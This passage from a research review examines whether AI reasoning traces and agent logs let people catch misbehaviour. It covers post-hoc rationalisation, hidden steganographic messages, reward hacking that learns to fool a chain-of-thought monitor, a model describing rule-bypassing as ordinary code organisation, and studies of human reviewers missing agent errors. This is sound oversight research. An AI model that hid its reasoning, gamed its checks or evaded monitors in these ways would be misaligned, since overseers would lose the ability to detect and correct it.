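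### Three failures and how to test for them

A model may settle on an answer first and write reasons for it afterwards. For example, if a prompt mentions that a professor favours option C, the model may pick C because of that remark but write a chemistry argument that never mentions the professor. Researchers test for this by planting hints and, when a hint changes the answer, checking whether the reasoning mentions it. If it does, the model has disclosed that one influence, but this is little evidence that it would disclose influences nobody planted.

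A model may also need to write text in order to compute an answer, even if the text doesn't describe the computation. Every extra token gives it another pass through its layers, so in principle even a row of dots could help. Researchers test whether the model uses what its reasoning says by deleting or altering parts of it and having the model answer from the changed version. If they change a correct intermediate result to a wrong one and the final answer changes to match, the model was using that step, although something unwritten may also have affected the answer.

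The third failure is steganography, in which a model hides information in its choice or order of words. Researchers test for it by rewording the reasoning while keeping its apparent meaning. If accuracy falls, the original wording carried information that an ordinary reader could not see. A pass shows that the model did not need a hidden code for that task, but the test would miss a hidden message with another purpose, such as a signal to another copy of the model.

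Davies and Bearman, who set out these failures for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argue that no single test catches all three. A constructed example shows why. Suppose four models each solve 80% of a set of hard problems with their reasoning intact, and researchers then change the text:

| Change to the reasoning | Text describes the computation | Justification after the fact | Scaffolding | Hidden meaning |
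|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 40% | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Replaced with dots | 40% | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| One step made wrong | 45% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Reworded | 80% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

A researcher who only deleted the text could not tell the honest model from the ones that use the text as scaffolding or to carry hidden meaning, and one who only reworded it would pass three of the four models. Real results are harder to interpret, because a model may notice the inserted error and correct it, and it may not need any text on easy problems.

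Experiments suggest that models sometimes write reasoning to justify an answer they have already chosen. Young cites 2023 experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut short, corrupted and paraphrased models' reasoning and found that the models could still reach correct answers. More recently, Boppana and colleagues used activation probes to show that models often commit to an answer early and then keep writing.

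### Hints planted in 12 open models

Young's study applied the hint test to 12 models whose weights anyone can download. It used six types of misleading hint and 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA, two standard collections of academic questions. Young searched the models' reasoning and final answers separately for keywords such as "professor" or "leaked".

| Type of hint | Cases where a model followed it | Mentioned only in the reasoning |
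|---|---|---|
| A supposed earlier answer | 652 | 72.2% |
| Leaked or stolen information | 3,239 | 62.7% |
| Information about the grader | 2,854 | 56.2% |
| Metadata | 1,538 | 55.4% |
| A visual pattern | 186 | 40.9% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,037 | 38.7% |

Young found that, overall, models that followed a hint mentioned it only in their reasoning in 55.4% of cases and nowhere in 11.8%. Those cases make up roughly 17% and 3.5% of all responses, which number about 35,000. Comparing the reasoning with the answer is more useful to an overseer. When a model followed the hint, its reasoning contained a relevant keyword in 88% of cases, while its answer contained one in only 33%.

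The models behind these averages differ widely. Step-3.5-Flash mentioned the hint only in its reasoning in 94.7% of cases, compared with 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. GPT-OSS-120B followed 819 hints and did not mention any of them in its answers.

However, a keyword is weak evidence of an admission. Young's list includes "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which often appear in ordinary reasoning, and a model can mention a professor without admitting that the professor's opinion decided the answer. The effect of the method is clearest for that type of hint. Keywords appeared somewhere in 97.6% of the cases, but a language model that judged the full reasoning in Young's companion study of the same data rated only 53.9% of such cases as faithful. Another of Young's studies found that changing only the classifier could move measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points.

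The hint may also have had no influence in some of the 1,236 cases where Young found no mention of it, because a model can pick the hinted answer by mistake. Suppose a model would get 15% of four-option questions wrong without a hint, with its errors spread evenly across the three wrong options. It would then match a misleading hint by chance 5% of the time. That would be 1,750 matches in 35,000 responses, more than the 1,236 cases.

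Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, calculate how much this uncertainty matters. Take the earlier example of a model that succeeds in 20% of runs without a hint and 80% with it, and a monitor that attributes 60% of the successful runs to the hint. Out of 100 successes with the hint, suppose the hint caused 75 and the other 25 would have happened anyway. If all 60 of the monitor's attributions fall among the 75, it has caught 80% of the successes that the hint caused. If 25 of them fall among the others, it has caught only 35 of the 75, or 47%. In general,

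(*d* + *R* − 1)/*R* ≤ true detection rate ≤ *d*/*R*

where *d* is the share of successes that the monitor attributes to the hint and *R* is the smallest share that the hint could have caused. (Values below 0 or above 1 count as 0 and 1.) The standard score uses only the upper limit, so it can make a model look considerably easier to monitor than it is.

### What developers reported in 2026

OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6 Astra describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Astra scored lower when monitors read only its reasoning, though on several of these tests the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared texts of equal length. When monitors could also see its actions, Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most text lengths.

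The gap between reasoning and behaviour did not close on two tests. Information that OpenAI had planted shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale", which looks like justification after the fact. On impossible programming tasks, Astra often described its ways around the rules as ordinary code organisation, while Sol had been more open about bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not think the milder wording was necessarily deliberate, but a monitor could miss the rule-breaking either way.

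OpenAI also measured *controllability*, a model's ability to shape its reasoning on request. The test gives the model a problem and an instruction about how to write its reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or use only lowercase letters. Long reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction in only 1.7% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, but Astra did so in 60.9%. In one example, OpenAI asked a history question and told each model to think about anything else. Astra wrote in its reasoning about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then answered correctly.

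A model that cannot shape its reasoning when asked probably cannot disguise it either, so low controllability is reassuring. High controllability is only a warning sign, because a model may never use that ability to mislead anyone. The history question also required recall rather than a long calculation, so Astra could write about something else and still answer it.

The cause is still unclear. OpenAI says controllability rose during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and that the rise correlates with Astra's greater ability to work without written reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task Astra can do this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning in training, and quite confident that changes to the model's design do not explain the rise in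 controllability. Davies and Bearman cite press reports that Astra uses a "looped" design, which lets it do more reasoning internally, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. OpenAI's statement about design covers only controllability, so a design change could still have reduced how much Astra needs to write.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind report smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning than Claude Mythos Preview with the most effective prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos 5.1 and the generally available Fable 5.1 as two configurations of one model, so the finding probably applies to both. Anthropic's audits also consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, though less in more powerful models. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor, but its controllability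 was no higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's at equal lengths. The companies used different tests, so these results cannot show whose model is easiest to monitor.

OpenAI cautions that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. That is true of the results on evasion, but the lower scores on its standard tests came without that instruction. OpenAI also argues that Astra is better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal programming tasks, its monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by Sol.

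When a model has become harder to monitor, a drop in flags may mean that it misbehaves less or that the monitor misses more. For missed cases to explain the whole drop, the monitor would have to catch Astra's serious misbehaviour less than half as often as Sol's. This seems unlikely for actions such as deleting data, which are visible in the commands. Missed cases are a more realistic concern for milder problems such as deception and hidden uncertainty, where OpenAI also reports fewer flags.

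According to the technology news site TNW (2026), the 2025 joint paper on monitorability urged developers to publish such results and weigh them when deciding whether to deploy a model. OpenAI published them and released Astra anyway, arguing that a model's alignment is the main safeguard. It says it will not accept further losses beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model behaves well outside training. It also expects that similar declines in future models would soon leave it much less able to detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

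### How training can weaken the link

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Suppose a model attempts a programming task 100 times. It cheats in 40 attempts, all of which pass the tests, and its reasoning mentions the cheating in 30 of them. It works honestly in the other 60, of which 12 pass. If the developer rewards every pass, 10 of the 52 rewarded attempts, or 19%, are cheats that the reasoning doesn't mention. If the developer also withholds the reward whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, only 22 attempts are rewarded, and the same 10 unmentioned cheats make up 45% of them. The penalty stops rewarding the cheating that a monitor could see in the reasoning, so the remaining cheating receives a larger share of the reward.

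Baker and colleagues found this effect in OpenAI's models, and many developers now avoid grading the reasoning directly, though that may not be enough. Guan and colleagues warned in *Monitoring Monitorability* that different training data or continued scaling might also make reasoning less informative. Anwar and colleagues have since shown that reasoning can become misleading without any pressure from a monitor.

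They trained small, 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on three tasks with deliberate loopholes. In a coding task, the model could see two of the three tests and write code that passed only those. In a mathematics task, any negative number counted as correct. In the third task, the model translated mathematical statements into the formal language Lean and was rewarded for any statement that compiled, even a meaningless one.

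On the mathematics and Lean tasks, the model's reasoning became misleading when it earned rewards only for the task. It wrote plausible working, including correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that exploited the loophole. Adding a reward for satisfying a monitor made the problem worse on all three tasks. On the coding task, the model cheated less for about 400 training steps, then learned to fool the monitor and returned to cheating. The experiments used small models in settings that encouraged cheating, so they cannot explain what happened to Astra. But they suggest that training could have been the cause even if OpenAI's assurance about grading pressure is correct.

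### Training models to be easier to monitor

Anwar and colleagues then tried to reverse the effect with a reward based on the mutual information between the reasoning and the output. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem. For each attempt, they compare how likely the output is after its own reasoning with how likely it is on average after the reasoning of all 16:

reward = ln(probability after its own reasoning / average probability after all 16)

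If an output has a 40% chance after its own reasoning and a 5% chance on average across the reasoning from all 16 attempts, the reward is ln 8, or 2.1. If all 16 attempts contain the same respectable-looking reasoning, the output is equally likely after any of them and the reward is ln 1, or 0. The method doesn't require anyone to label which attempts cheated. It also adjusts the reward for the output's length and caps it.

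With this reward added, the model stopped cheating on the coding task and never began on the mathematics task. On the Lean task it cheated less but did not stop. Anwar and colleagues also scored the reasoning's coverage of the necessary steps, from 0 to 4:

| What the training rewarded | Coding | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and satisfying the monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
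| Task, monitor and mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

A developer who reported only legibility and coverage scores could make misleading reasoning look excellent. In mathematics, the model that learned to fool the monitor scored almost the same on coverage as the one that didn't cheat (3.27 against 3.33), and legibility was above 3.9 in every case.

A model might also earn the new reward by repeating its answer in its reasoning without explaining it. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained the larger GPT-OSS-120B and told it that the grader favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of its reasoning texts with at least two copies of the answer rose from 4% to 55%. A second model classified only about 1% as explicit attempts to game the grader, and Anwar and colleagues conclude that current models do not seem to exploit the reward. The increase in copying is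 still a reason for caution.

Fu and colleagues worked on the problem that hint tests measure, whether the reasoning discloses an influence. They built pairs of prompts with and without added information, such as a suggested answer or an incentive to deceive, and tried three kinds of training:

- The model learned from fixed examples that described the added information's role.
- It earned rewards for reasoning that matched its answer.
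- It wrote its own reasoning, while a copy of the original model with extra guidance scored each word.

They tested each version on 12 tasks with three different monitors. The score, from 0 to 100, combines the detection rate with the share of unaffected cases that the monitor correctly passes. In this table, the upper and lower scores use the two limits on the detection rate, and the ranges cover every combination of training method and monitor:

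| Model | Upper score before training | Change in upper score | Change in lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 60 to 76 | +2.8 to +8.9 | +2.9 to +13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60 to 74 | 0.0 to +5.8 | +0.1 to +6.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2-24B | 43 to 48 | +2.8 to +30.5 | −0.2 to +25.1 |

The upper score rose in all 27 combinations and the lower score in 26. Mistral, which had the most room to improve, made the largest gain, from 45.8 to 76.3. Despite the average gains, scores on some individual tasks fell substantially.

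In one example prompt, a VPN app secretly collects data, and downloads may suffer if its marketing doesn't stress privacy. The untrained model wrote that it must refuse to deceive people, then recommended promoting the app's privacy. The trained versions gave the same dishonest recommendation, but wrote in their reasoning that the pressure for downloads was behind it, so an overseer reading the reasoning could spot the problem.

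The reward-based method could make behaviour worse. A model earned 4 points if it did what the added information encouraged and said so, earned 0 if it did neither, and lost 2 if its reasoning and answer disagreed. On the deception tasks, it therefore earned more for deceiving someone and saying so in its reasoning than for resisting the pressure to deceive. A developer would have to correct that incentive before using the method on a real product. Fu and colleagues say that their results do not establish greater faithfulness, and they did not test models that were trying to conceal something.

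### What would settle the question

Davies and Bearman argue that chain-of-thought monitoring depends on five conditions, and propose that developers disclose an indicator for each:

| Condition | What developers would disclose |
|---|---|
| The reasoning exists, and the model needs it for complex tasks | The raw reasoning and relevant design details, to qualified outsiders |
| People can read it | A legibility score |
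| It reflects the actual computation | Results from tests for all three failures |
| A monitor can catch harmful behaviour from it | The share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitor |
| It adds to what actions reveal | The gain over monitoring actions alone |

Davies and Bearman's November 2026 audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that no company discloses all five indicators. They say reporting all five is feasible because at least one developer has reported each. But they rate every company's disclosure on the first four as only partial, so nobody has yet shown that full reporting of those four is practical. They chose the five indicators from 21 candidates using their own scores, which they describe as indicative, for qualities such as usefulness and ease of reporting.

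Of the five, outside access would do the most to resolve the dispute, because outsiders cannot repeat the other tests without the raw reasoning. Developers have already shared their internal models' raw reasoning with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in a pilot assessment. Anthropic is also willing in some cases to share details of its models' design, but worries about leaks.

With that access, evaluators could run hint, alteration and rewording tests on the same model and the same hard tasks, before and after its final training stages. They would need to compare reasoning of equal length and report both limits on the detection rate. The results would show which failure occurs and whether those stages made it more common.

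Such tests still rely on situations that researchers set up. To learn about ordinary use, a developer could collect cases of misbehaviour confirmed from logs or outcomes, then check how often the misbehaviour was disclosed in the written reasoning. About 200 cases per model would usually be enough to distinguish a disclosure rate of 80% from one of 90%. At the rate of serious flags in OpenAI's simulation, finding 200 would take about 320,000 of Astra's tasks. The developer would have to find them without reading the reasoning, because otherwise the sample would contain too many disclosed cases. The count would still miss misbehaviour that leaves no clear record, such as failing a test on purpose.

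## Does more detail help people find errors?

Even a chain of thought that perfectly matches a model's behaviour could fail to help an overseer who reads it and misses the mistake. People directing unmanned vehicles made better decisions when they saw an agent's reasons, but they saw only a few facts about each plan. Agents that browse the web or write code leave much longer records, and in small studies people have missed many of the errors in them.

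### Three studies of a web-browsing agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. The agent's trace contains the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

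In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could watch the agent, edit its plan or take over the browser. The participants and the agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but trusted it anyway.

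In the failed pizza order, by contrast, the log itself was wrong. It listed three items in the cart when the browser contained two. The participant believed the log, and reading it more closely would not have helped.

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the second study tried three shorter displays of finished tasks. The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order. The *citation* display gave the answer in prose, with links to screenshots. The *specification* listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. The full trace remained available alongside each one. The counts in this table follow from the published percentages:

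| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best, but each display had its own set of tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. People also spent longer on it. Eight of the participants ranked the displays by how well they supported checking and put the original full trace slightly ahead of all three summaries, although participants liked the full trace least overall.

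For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace. Each requirement had a tick, a question mark or a cross, and linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

### What 12 participants can show

The researchers report their results as *Hedges' g*, which expresses a difference between two averages in units of the typical spread of the data:

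*g* = (difference between the averages / pooled standard deviation) × a correction for small samples

For example, participants who caught an error took an average of 270.8 seconds with the ordinary trace and 229.6 with the new interface. The pooled standard deviation was 61.7 seconds, so the standardized difference is −41.2/61.7 = −0.67, and the correction brings it to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

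| | Ordinary trace | New interface | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, errors caught | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | about −1.5 to 0.1 |
| Confidence (1 to 7), errors missed | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |
| Confidence, right answers accepted | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 | −0.84 to 0.35 |

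Only the interval for confidence in missed errors excludes zero, and it barely does. That effect is also one of nine the researchers report, so it could easily be a fluke.

The published averages also imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from right answers, because participants wrongly rejected two of them with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. So there is no sign that the new interface helped people find more errors, but 24 judgements with each interface are too few to rule out a large benefit. If the judgements were independent, the 95% interval for the difference in detection rates would extend about 28 percentage points either side of zero.

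The confidence scores are more worrying, if they hold up. With the ordinary trace, participants were much less confident when they accepted a wrong answer (3.64) than a right one (5.05), so an organisation could have sent low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer. With the new interface, the two scores were almost equal (4.82 and 4.71), so confidence would not have helped identify which approvals to check again.

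### A reasonable process with a wrong answer

Participants who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues argue that detail misleads people in this way. A full trace contains the faulty step but overwhelms the reader, while a summary is easy to read but can hide a fault in how the agent carried out its plan. In both cases, people rely on whether the overall approach makes sense.

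A reasonable-looking process is weak evidence that an answer is right, because an agent often follows the same plan whether it succeeds or fails. In the aquarium task, the plan was to find both prices, multiply and subtract, which looks just as sensible when the agent has invented the youth price. If half of an agent's answers are wrong, and the process looks reasonable for 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, then seeing a reasonable process should lower a reader's estimate of the chance of error only from 50% to about 47%.

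*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found similar shortcuts in real work. The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them also at Microsoft. Some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites another finding from these interviews, that developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

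The Microsoft experiments did not isolate the effect of accurate information. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand but followed the agent's account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met received a green tick. They suspect these ticks made people overconfident. Some participants may have missed errors because they read the display carefully and believed it, not because they overlooked a visible fault.

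Participants also asked for information that a list of actions doesn't contain, such as what the agent looked for and failed to find, or which other sources it could have used. They valued the list of assumptions, and some used it to find errors. People would have learned more about the aquarium answer from the line "the youth price is an estimate" than from another page of browser actions.

### Do explanations make people too trusting?

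Researchers have studied for years whether explanations help people decide when to accept advice from simpler AI systems. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) identified a flaw in many of the experiments that appeared to show they do. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and the two together 75%. When the AI is this much more accurate than people, anything that makes them accept its advice more often raises their accuracy, even if they have understood nothing.

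Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as their participants. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, unassisted people were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 88% when the display also highlighted the words behind the answer. Explanations made no significant difference on the other tasks either, and explanations written by a person did no better than the AI's.

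The averages conceal a change that matters for oversight. Explanations tended to make people accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Suppose an AI is right in 84 of 100 cases, and an explanation persuades people to accept two more of the right answers and two more of the wrong ones. Overall accuracy is the same, but people now miss another 2 of the 16 errors. An overseer whose job is to catch those errors has become worse at it. (Book reviews were an exception. There, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy on its mistakes by 5%, perhaps because those mistakes were obvious to most people.)

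The researchers also tried a display that argued for the two most likely answers when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. One likely reason is that someone who doubts an answer still has to work out the right one. Some overseers don't have to do that. For example, a person who doubts a command to delete shared files can stop it without knowing what the agent should have done instead.

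### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that one reason explanations often fail to help people find errors is that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, the explanation gives them no new reason to check.

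Researchers tested this with mazes. An AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one of four exits, and some participants also saw its proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so the highlighting always included visible proof of the error. In small and medium mazes, seeing the path made no detectable difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers.

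The form of the explanation mattered as much as its content. When the researchers wrote the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong answers as often as they did with no explanation. When the display turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze.

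A constructed example shows how the argument applies to an agent's work. Suppose an agent is wrong 20% of the time and each undetected error costs its user an hour. A check that catches every error then saves an average of 12 minutes, so the user should check only when that takes less than 12 minutes:

| Task and evidence | Time to redo the task | Time to check the evidence | What a rational user does |
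|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, any explanation | 3 minutes | 2 minutes | Checks, and would have done so anyway |
| Hard task, long trace | 30 minutes | 25 minutes | Accepts without checking |
| Hard task, direct evidence | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | Checks because of the evidence |

The last row is the only one in which the information changes what the user does. If the user lost three hours to an error, a check would save 36 minutes on average, and even the long trace would be worth reading.

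This may explain why the new interface in the third Microsoft study cut the time people needed to catch an error by only 15%, from 271 seconds to 230. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that this may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces.

Making errors easier to check does not always help people find them. Anyone can see when a path in a maze crosses a wall, but an agent's mistake may be less obvious. People can also be careless when a check is quick. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command that they could read in seconds.

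### Combining people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, provides the broadest evidence. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). Neither explaining the AI's output nor displaying its confidence made a significant difference.

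What did matter was who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both of them (*g* = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding people made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from one earlier study illustrate this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

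The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to override the AI. If so, an explanation helps only overseers with enough expertise to evaluate it. Such overseers become harder to find as AI systems become more capable than the people who supervise them.

Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone.

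That result may reflect the flaw that Bansal and colleagues identified rather than a benefit of detail. The gains over people alone were also larger when the AI was better at the task than the person, and in those cases an explanation could raise accuracy just by making people defer more. The researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory and say it cannot establish causes. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, with only limited human checks.

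Both meta-analyses compare average performance, so they don't measure oversight directly. An overseer may be there to prevent a few disasters. A person who slightly lowers an agent's average accuracy could still be worth having if they reliably stop it from deleting a database. The experiments give little reason to assume people will do this, but they don't rule it out.

### Overseers without time or authority

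Some critics think that research on displays misses the larger problem. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) write that effective oversight requires knowledge of the system, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour and timely intervention. They argue that companies provide pause buttons and approval prompts but leave users without the time, authority or expertise to use them well, and that users then take the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing.

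In one of their examples, a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words to find which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. A user reading 240 words a minute would need about half an hour to read the messages, but could answer the question with an atlas and a list of presidents.

But Passi and Singh also describe a case where only the detail could expose the fault. Researchers in a biology laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the accepted range, though a less typical fly would have given a wrong answer. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the procedure.

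*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* claims that "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper accepts that better tools are part of the solution, but argues that explanations rely on abilities that using AI weakens. Training might make the problem worse if developers treat approvals as a sign of success, because a system could then learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired reviewers approve.

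This feedback loop is plausible, but the paper offers no direct evidence that it has happened. Its evidence for lasting harm comes largely from people who use AI to do their work rather than oversee it. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports research closer to oversight. People relied more over time on assistance that gave direct answers, and this reliance then made them worse at detecting even obvious errors. Samir Passi co-wrote the developer interview study, the Data & Society report and the position paper, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

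The institutional critics are right that a better display can't by itself give overseers time or authority. But an overseer with plenty of both can still be fooled by a process that looks reasonable, so their argument doesn't show that displays are unimportant. A better display can also free up time by cutting a 30-minute check to five minutes, unless the employer then assigns six times as many checks.

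### Information that exposes a fault

The evidence so far favours information that makes a particular error easy to see over information that describes everything the agent did. Passi and Singh call for transparency that is "actionable, not exhaustive", and the same laboratory provides an example. A fly's left and right legs alternate when it walks, so a researcher who plots the positions of the two leg tips can see at a glance whether the analysis still matches that pattern, without reading the agent's code.

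Such cues work only for errors somebody anticipated. The researcher also described a fault that the plot would not reveal, in which two programming languages number the video frames differently, so every label moves by one frame. An overseer who depends on a few good cues therefore needs another check for unfamiliar errors, such as an occasional full review of a randomly chosen run.

A larger experiment could settle much of the dispute. Researchers would collect real agent runs with known outcomes, about one in ten of them wrong, and randomly assign people to see one of four displays:

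- the answer alone
- the full trace
- a summary of the process
- the answer with the evidence most likely to expose a fault, such as the page where a price should appear

The researchers would write the summaries from the facts rather than the agent's account, to separate misreading from misinformation. Half the people in each group would have ample time and could reject answers freely. The other half would have a quota to meet and would have to justify each rejection. The researchers would count the wrong answers people accepted and the right answers they rejected, and record each person's time and confidence.

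A study would need about 160 people per group to distinguish a detection rate of 54%, as in the Microsoft study, from one of 69%. Each person would judge ten answers, one of them wrong, which would take 40 minutes at four minutes an answer. If direct evidence helped only the people with ample time, the institutional critics would have the better explanation. If it helped people equally whether or not they had ample time, developers would have a strong reason to redesign their displays without waiting for employers to change anything.

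## How soon and how often overseers need information

Information that exposes a fault helps only if it reaches someone who can still act on it. People who favour approval prompts and live monitoring want it to arrive before any harm occurs. Those who want fewer approval requests rely more on later checks, when reviewers can see the whole record without delaying the work. The better approach depends on the action, and most of all on whether it can be undone.

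### What each moment can still prevent

Overseers who review an action later have more information about it but can prevent less of its harm. An overseer who must approve an action before it runs can prevent all of its harm, but has to judge it from the proposed command and a prediction of its effects. Someone who watches the agent work also sees partial results, and can prevent any harm that has not happened yet. An auditor has the full record, including the outcome, but can only repair the damage and stop it from happening again.

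In this constructed example, three mistakes would each cause a loss of 100 if nobody ever stepped in. A live overseer acts one hour after a mistake begins, and an auditor acts a day later. Both recognise every mistake.

| Mistake | Loss avoided by approval beforehand | By live monitoring | By an audit the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting a shared file that has a backup | 100 | 99 | 90 |
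| Copying confidential records to a public site over five hours | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Emailing a confidential file to a stranger | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Approval prevents 10 more in losses than an audit does for the file, and 100 more for the email. The earlier rule for asking should count only this difference as the loss. If asking a question causes a loss of 5, the agent should ask about the file only when its confidence is below 50%, but about the email whenever its confidence is below 95%. Live monitoring is most useful for the copying, which takes hours. It cannot prevent the email, because the agent sends it in a second.

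Developers can vary the timing in this way because the software around a model controls which actions wait for a person's approval. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this software the harness and describes approval checkpoints as a way to limit an agent's autonomy. It also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents fail. A checkpoint before an irreversible action restores one of those opportunities but adds some delay.

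Some actions are reversible only for a while. A leaked password does little damage if its owner changes it before anyone uses it, and a backup can restore lost data only until somebody deletes it. Even a thorough audit is too late to help reverse an action if it happens after that time.

Pausing an agent is usually easy to reverse, so overseers can reasonably do it on weak evidence. For example, if a pause costs $10 and would prevent a $1,000 loss if there is a real problem, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real problem is above 1%.

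### A model of how often to check

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how the interval between checks, their quality and the speed of the response combine. In the model, faults are rare, start at random times and persist until somebody finds them. An overseer checks every *T* hours. Each check catches an existing fault with probability *p*, independently of earlier checks, and the response then takes *d* hours.

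On average, a fault starts halfway between two checks, so the next check comes *T*/2 hours later. Catching the fault takes 1/*p* checks on average, which adds 1/*p* − 1 further intervals. The average exposure, from the start of the fault to the end of the response, is therefore

exposure = *T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) + *d* = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2) + *d*

If checks run every 4 hours, each check catches half of the faults still present, and the response takes 2 hours, the average exposure is 4 × 1.5 + 2 = 8 hours.

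Now suppose that each check costs *c*, faults start at a rate of *r* per hour, and each undetected fault costs *h* per hour. Then

cost per hour = *c*/*T* + *r* × *h* × [*T*(1/*p* − 1/2) + *d*]

More frequent checks raise the first term and lower the second. The total is lowest when

*T* = √(*c* / [*r* × *h* × (1/*p* − 1/2)])

If a check costs 10, a fault starts once every 50 hours and each fault costs 100 an hour, then *r* × *h* is 2. The results are:

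| Chance that a check catches a fault | Best interval | Cost per hour, immediate response | Cost per hour, two-hour response |
|---|---|---|---|
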